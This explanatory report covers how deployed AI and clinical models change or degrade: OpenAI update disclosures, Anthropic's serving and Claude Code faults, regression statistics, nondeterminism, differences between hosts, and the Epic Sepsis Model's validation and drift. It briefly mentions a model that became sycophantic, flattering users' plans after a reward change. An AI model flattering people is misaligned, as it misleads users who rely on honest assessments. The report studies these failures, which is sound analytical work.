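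Monitoring after release has caught at least one fault. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that the company had withdrawn a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. But people still notice things that evaluations miss. Users and employees spotted a growing habit of mentioning goblins, which no evaluation had flagged. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. It was harmless, but as in April 2025, a reward had changed behaviour that its designers weren't measuring.

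OpenAI has followed through least on its promise to explain limitations. It warned of lower audio quality and occasional stray sounds with a voice update in June 2025, but its notes for the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant mention only improvements. So does the entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Pro, which lists faster responses and better use of tools.

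### Changes under an unchanged name

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, introduced the term "update opacity" for the problem faced by the clinician described earlier, who cannot tell why an updated system answers differently. In April 2025, many ChatGPT users could not easily tell even that the model had changed. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and put little detail in its release notes, though Altman posted that it improved "both intelligence and personality". A user whose business plan suddenly won praise had no way to tell whether this was because the plan had improved or because the model had changed.

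Companies that build products on a model face the same problem on a larger scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) notes that developers could access the February 2026 version of GPT-5.2 Instant under the name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". A name like this points to whichever version is current, so last month's test results may describe a model that the product no longer uses.

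Ferrario and Hatherley identify several ways users end up uninformed. Nobody may have recorded the relevant information, or it may be in documents that users can't reach in time, or it may be too technical to help them. The first of these happened with sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI had no release test for it, so even full release notes could not have given users a figure.

To decide whether an update crosses their disclosure threshold, they compare measurements of the current version with those taken when the system first went into use. In the simplest form of the rule, the provider must disclose an update when

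$$\sum_k \left| m_k(t_0) - m_k(t_i) \right| > \varepsilon$$

where $m_k(t_0)$ is the original value of measurement $k$, $m_k(t_i)$ is its value after update $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. The fixed starting point matters. If three updates each move one measurement by 0.04 in the same direction and the threshold is 0.1, comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger a notice, while comparing with the original triggers one at the third update. That would suit a model that became more sycophantic over several versions. But the rule can only detect changes in what the provider measures, and a provider without a sycophancy test would have had nothing to enter in the sum.

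Their medical example shows how patients can suffer when doctors aren't told about an update. A hospital network upgrades its scanners, and the supplier of a stroke-triage system retrains it to work with them. Average performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know this makes a triage decision, and the patient deteriorates. The supplier can prove that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change, which a one-line notice on the triage screen could have explained.

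### Updates also repair faults

Frequent updates can also make systems better. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous default model on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer inadequate responses in sensitive conversations. A rule that delayed either update by a month would have left people with the worse version for that time. A model that is never updated can also get worse. In Hatherley's example, a celebrity's diagnosis sends many more people to be tested for a rare disease, so a diagnostic model trained on earlier patients becomes less accurate.

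This is a good argument against freezing models and slow approvals, but a weak defence of the April release, which was missing one test from a process that already had several. A better model also does not always lead to better decisions straight away. Hatherley cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a system until they had learned how the new version behaved. Advance notice, or a period when both versions are available, should reduce this loss of accuracy. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, only paying users could keep the old version, for three months.

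Large updates also combine improvements with faults, so staff can't reverse one without the other. OpenAI kept a sycophantic March version because the same update had improved the model's maths and coding. Smaller updates that staff can reverse separately would make that choice easier, but users and deployers would have more versions to keep up with.

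## Running the model: how Claude got worse while its weights stayed the same

A model can get worse without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. This happened to Anthropic's model Claude twice. Faults in the serving stack caused the first decline, in August and September 2025. The serving stack is the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that turn a trained model into a running service. Faults in a harness caused the second decline, in March and April 2026. A harness is the software that many products wrap around a model to supply its instructions, memory and tools.

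### Misrouted requests and stray characters

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, and aims to give users the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults.

The first began on 5 August, when routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. These servers gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually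 went there too, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on its own platforms by 16 September.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

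### How the likeliest token disappeared

The third fault was in the code that chooses each token. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampling code then ranks the tokens, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the code should always take the most likely token. Claude is too large for one chip, so the chips have to exchange data before they can rank the tokens.

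Claude calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed and left others at 16. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes produced different results.

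That can lose a token. In an invented example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4520, which bf16 rounds to 0.4512. One step records the highest probability as 0.4520. The next step keeps only tokens that are at least this likely, but it uses the rounded value, so it discards the most likely token because 0.4512 is less than 0.4520.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 it deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision mismatch behind the problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To find the top tokens quickly, the code used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely ones, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations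 and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. If that token had a probability of 95%, the model then chose from tokens that shared the other 5%.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching problems, and in Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug in that model. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was no longer as slow as it had been.

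Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad token. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Because the three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not reveal a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day to how requests were routed.

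### A forgetful harness

The 2026 faults were in the harness of Claude Code and two related products, and did not affect developers who called the model directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests, medium effort had been only slightly less capable and much faster. Anthropic explained the trade-off in a message in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most of them left the setting at medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

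The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made each edit. The service also caches the processed conversation, which reduces the processing needed for the next message, but it clears the cache after a period of inactivity. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to reduce what the model had to reprocess. Instead, the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped later messages from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

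Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' own use all failed to catch this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a quick test never reaches. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code with enough surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

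The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same drop. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that evaluation included or how many other evaluations showed no drop.

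### Why averages hide such faults

A drop of three points is hard to see in an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. When each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks per version, $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the drop to be detected. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. At a success rate of 70%, detecting a drop of three points takes about 3,700 tasks per version. A popular coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems. With that many, the smallest drop that a test could detect this reliably is about eight points.

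A rare fault is much harder to detect. Suppose each task is a single request, and the 0.8% of requests that go to the wrong server always fail. Since 70% of them would otherwise have succeeded, the average falls by only 0.56 points. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so the test needs about 105,000 tasks per version. The test requests must also pass through the same routing as customers' requests, because a benchmark that runs on a correctly configured server will never detect this fault, however many tasks it has.

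Sorting the results by server makes the same fault obvious. If requests normally fail 30% of the time, five failures in a row on one group of servers would happen by chance about one time in 400.

Miller also recommends giving both versions the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The benefit depends on how often answers change when nothing is wrong.

### Different answers at temperature zero

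The same prompt often produces different answers at temperature zero, where it should always produce the same one. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct answers in 1,000 runs.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size changes with the load on the server, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025),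 identified this variation in batch size as the main reason answers vary.

These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs of a model on the same question. When choosing the same next word, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the other, and the two answers diverged from there. Models that reason at length are especially likely to diverge this way, because they write thousands of tokens and their top two candidates are often close.

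Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, across the configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | bf16 (16-bit) | FP16 (16-bit) | FP32 (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
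| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The nine-point figure looks worse than it is, because nine points is only about three problems on this 30-problem test. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's score varied by about one point. Still, a researcher who ran the smaller test once could easily mistake the effect of a different GPU for a change in the model.

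Calculating in 32 bits almost removes the variation, and Yuan and colleagues offer software that does this but still stores the weights in 16 bits. Another remedy, which LMSYS has built into its serving software, is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation. It recalculates only the model's last step in 32 bits, and only when the top tokens' scores are close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of answers that matched exactly between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. The benefit vanished with batches of eight or more, and busy services usually run large batches.

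### Comparing answer by answer

Rounding changes individual answers without making the model worse on average. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,282 questions. They repeated the test four times: once with nothing changed, once with different serving software, once on one GPU instead of eight, and once on another type of GPU. In each repeat, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The average moved by at most 0.14 points, because about as many results improved as got worse.

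Their test for a real decline uses only the questions whose result changed. If the model is no worse, about half of these should have gone from right to wrong. When the team stored part of the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Their percentages imply that about 2,280 results changed, some 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. An equally good model would produce a split this uneven less than once in 50,000 times. With a larger model, the test detected a drop of only 0.3 points.

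This method would also make the misrouting easier to find. If 2% of results change even without the misrouting, detecting the 0.56-point drop takes about 6,400 tasks, each attempted by both versions, instead of 105,000 for each version. But that estimate holds only at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.3, Kübler and colleagues saw about 20% of results change between runs on one benchmark, and at that rate detecting the drop takes about 51,000 tasks.

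### Checks aimed at one kind of fault

A targeted check can need far fewer requests, because it tests for something a working model almost never does. A model can fail a coding task for hundreds of reasons, but Thai characters in an English answer almost always indicate a fault. If a fault did this in 0.8% of answers, 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of seeing it at least once, and one case would be enough to start an investigation. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the 2025 faults. However, somebody has to think of a fault before they can write a test for it, and this test would not have detected the misrouting or the deleted reasoning.

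Near-ties between tokens, which cause much of the noise at temperature zero, also help detect any kind of change to a model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts on which a model switches between two first tokens. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. They sent such prompts daily to 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the provider's public log confirms that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per service per year.

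Some services also report token probabilities, which makes the check even cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and compare average probabilities over time. In the laboratory, this method detected as little as one step of extra training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But only 23% of the services they could reach supply the probabilities.

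Both methods detect that something changed but don't show whether the model got worse. They also work best when a change affects every request. The daily check used at most 15 requests per service, so on any given day it would have had only about an 11% chance of including a request that Anthropic misrouted in early August.

### The same model from different hosts

Anyone may run a model whose weights are public, so several companies often sell access to the same one. Researchers can compare these hosts to see how the serving stack affects the model's performance. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the 2025 AIME at each of eleven hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a median score of 93.3% at six of them, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed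 models. Azure's software was too old to recognise the reasoning-effort setting, so it ran every request at medium effort instead of high. After a fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. When Anthropic made medium effort the default in Claude Code seven months later, users had no comparable test of the effect.

In a similar comparison, described in *why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran several open models on 198 science questions, four times per host. Every model's scores differed between hosts, and the differences were larger for a newly released model than for an established one. Some hosts cut answers off early or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI counted requests that a host refused as wrong answers, so part of the difference reflects busy servers, though customers may not care why a request failed.

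The format of the prompt can matter more than the arithmetic. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's tests of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the serving program vLLM. Across 4,000 test requests, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM. The main cause was that vLLM, as a security precaution, dropped a setting it did not recognise, so prompts ended without the marker for the start of the model's reply. Fixing this and a second formatting fault raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not offered in the request, which Moonshot's service blocks with additional software.

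Moonshot has since published six checks for hosts, listed in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Most of them target a particular weakness. For example, long mathematics problems expose memory faults that short questions miss, and another test measures whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which a host can afford but most of its customers cannot.

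Customers can at least check cheaply that they are getting the right model. Parikh identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services offering 13 open models, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, and the audit cost $7.20. One service sold Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. But 22 of the 96, including the four mismatches, answered differently from other hosts of the same model, so even a correctly named model may behave differently from one host to another. Such a difference does not prove a fault. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of a Llama model and found that some differed more than others from a reference copy, which could mean degraded service or just a different prompt format.

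### How far to believe the postmortems

Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders do not have the logs they would need to check them. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two faults on 9 September 2025 and said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. In the later postmortem, it added the corrupted tokens, which had affected Opus 4.1 in late August.

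Users trusted the 2026 account less. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that the faults had specific technical causes. These statements are compatible. Lower effort and shorter conversations save computing power as well as time, so nobody can tell from measurements of quality which motive mattered more.

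The most detailed user analysis covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Stella Laurenzo and reports its main findings, that Claude had begun to research less before editing files and to reason less deeply. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well, but the timing does not. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the version that benvanik (2026) posted, dates the start of the decline to February, before the first change that Anthropic lists. That version also has weaknesses, since its author says that Claude wrote it and had earlier deleted the January logs, so the comparison with better times rests on summaries. It linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as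 bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. The decline may have been real but wrongly attributed to this change, or there may have been another cause that Anthropic has not described.

Other outside figures are harder to use. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article does not explain how they measured it. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two different models, and a one-point difference is weak evidence that anything got worse.

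### What a requirement should name

A requirement for a running service should name the hardware, number format, sampling settings, reasoning effort, system prompt and version of the harness, and call for a new test when any of these changes. Anthropic has adopted parts of this. After the 2025 faults, it promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, make releases more gradual, and have more staff use the exact version that customers get.

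The tests also have to reproduce the conditions in which faults appear. Testing the servers alone would not have revealed the deleted reasoning, because the servers were working properly and the harness was sending them the wrong conversation. A test for that bug could resume a session after a simulated hour of inactivity, ask the model several questions about its earlier decisions, and block the release if the reasoning disappears after the first question.

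Finally, providers should record which server, software version and settings handled each request. Engineers could then compare failure rates across these combinations without reading private conversations. In August 2025, such records would have let Anthropic count the short requests sent to servers meant for long ones, a number that should have been close to zero.

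## The place of use: a sepsis warning model that did worse in a new hospital

A model can run as its developer intended and still do badly because the place where people use it differs from the places that supplied its data. The Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, is a well-documented example. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Its early signs are vague and quick treatment matters, so even a few hours' warning could save lives.

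Epic Systems, whose record software covers more than half of US patients, released the model in 2018. The first version gave each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combined the items into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated every 15 minutes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone independent had evaluated it.

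### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a model on data from a place or period not used to build it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

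They measured the model's discrimination, meaning how well its scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

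A hospital chooses a threshold for turning scores into alerts. Michigan's was 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it did not flag, was 83%. It flagged 18% of all stays and missed 1,709 septic patients. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, all but 183 had received antibiotics in time anyway.

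### Why seven alerts in eight were wrong

Take 1,000 stays, 70 of them with sepsis. A sensitivity of 33% gives 23 correct alerts. Among the other 930 stays, a specificity of 83% means false alerts for 17%, or 158. That makes 181 alerts, of which about one in eight is right. In general, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of stays with sepsis. The next table changes only $p$.

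| Stays with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 stays | False alerts per 1,000 stays | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 1 in 26 |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 1 in 8 |
| 15% | 50 | 145 | 1 in 4 |

The model is equally sensitive and specific at the first and third of these hospitals, but a nurse at the first would probably think it much worse than a nurse at the third would. At Michigan, an alarm that went off at random would be right 7% of the time, and the model's alarms were right 12% of the time, less than twice as often. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so staff could hardly have worked this out on the ward.

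### Epic's objections

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid-response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can, while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms.

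That is a fair point about the false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed more septic patients than the two-thirds the model already missed, and it could not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic also said that in real-time use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a real benefit, though it would have required 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each such patient.

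Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, on the grounds that hospital administrators could see the full formula. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, asking people not to "dunk" on the company. But he thought Epic's models deserved more scrutiny because Epic also controls the platform on which other developers' models have to run.

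### What differed between Epic's data and Michigan's wards

The drop to 0.63 reflects both a new hospital and a new definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify septic patients and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that departments and hospitals bill differently, and that a model built this way predicts which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise and when. His team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic had data from 405,000 patient encounters, but more data of the same kind would not have corrected the labels. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it didn't use the definition of sepsis that matters to hospitals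 and patients.

The timing of a model's alerts can make it look much more useful than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The score jumps at 12:15, partly because antibiotics are among the model's inputs, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00. Measured against those criteria, the model gave nearly two hours' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

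A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital measured this effect. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model ranked septic patients above others 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up clinicians' own suspicion through the tests and treatments they ordered. Because the hospital and the model were the same in all three calculations, a requirement such as "AUC above 0.8" is nearly meaningless unless it specifies when the scores must come from.

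The model's performance also depends on the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version at four US health systems using a single definition of sepsis, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the definition stayed fixed, this is better evidence for the effect of place than the 2021 result. It also shows that the old model could do well somewhere. An earlier comparison, in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Such patients often have abnormal test results for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to pick out. So a hospital with more sepsis doesn't necessarily get the better alerts that the table above would suggest.

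Departments within a single hospital can differ too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a 2026 study, found that 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in patient numbers, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results.

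### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each health system can train it further on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four systems that had done this extra training. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Alerts that are right |
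|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and Epic's own AUC estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But no single threshold would suit all four systems. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its septic patients. MetroHealth's alerts were right more often than Michigan's, although sepsis was less than half as common there, because the model raised false alarms for only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan.

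Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These were 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to 42%, though the model had little time to give a warning for patients who arrived already septic.

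False alarms remain the main practical problem. For each patient who would become septic within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

The new version's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested it on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The model's AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under one meant for public health surveillance. The number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across the three definitions.

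Their evidence on clinicians' suspicion is less reassuring than Wong and colleagues'. Excluding scores calculated after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but excluding those calculated after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

No one has shown that the new version saves lives, either. Dutta and colleagues cite one study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the Epic model. That study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff began to look harder for sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if the alerts helped nobody.

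Epic reported that by August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Drift after launch

A model's test results reflect the hospital as it was during the test. Dataset shift, usually called drift when it builds up over time, is a change in the patients or the data that makes a model less accurate. The COVID-19 pandemic caused a sudden shift. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in the Epic model's alerts even though cancelled operations had left the hospitals with fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported getting too many.

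The extra alerts do not prove that the model had become less accurate. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that more than a quarter of patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and that even accurate alerts can overwhelm a busy ward. Counting alerts is an easy way to spot a possible problem, but someone still has to check patients' records to find out why the number rose.

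Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC week by week and found no drift. Their study lasted less than six months, and the model did not change during that time, so it provides little evidence about drift over several years.

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff start to act on alerts. Common definitions of sepsis require that a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a doubtful case can be recorded as sepsis, and the model appears to have been right. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, so that a useful alert is counted as a false one. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version went live, so it is unlikely that alerts caused many doubtful cases to be recorded as sepsis at their four sites.

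### What US rules ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has drafted guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft warns that performance may degrade in use and advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

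The agency is also looking for better ways to monitor AI devices in real use. In autumn 2025 it asked the public how to evaluate them. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request stressed continuous monitoring, whereas most earlier FDA guidance on real-world evidence dealt with one-time studies. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, a non-profit that collects reports of problems with medical devices, announced an FDA contract to help develop a monitoring method. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) says he gave no timetable and named no hospitals.

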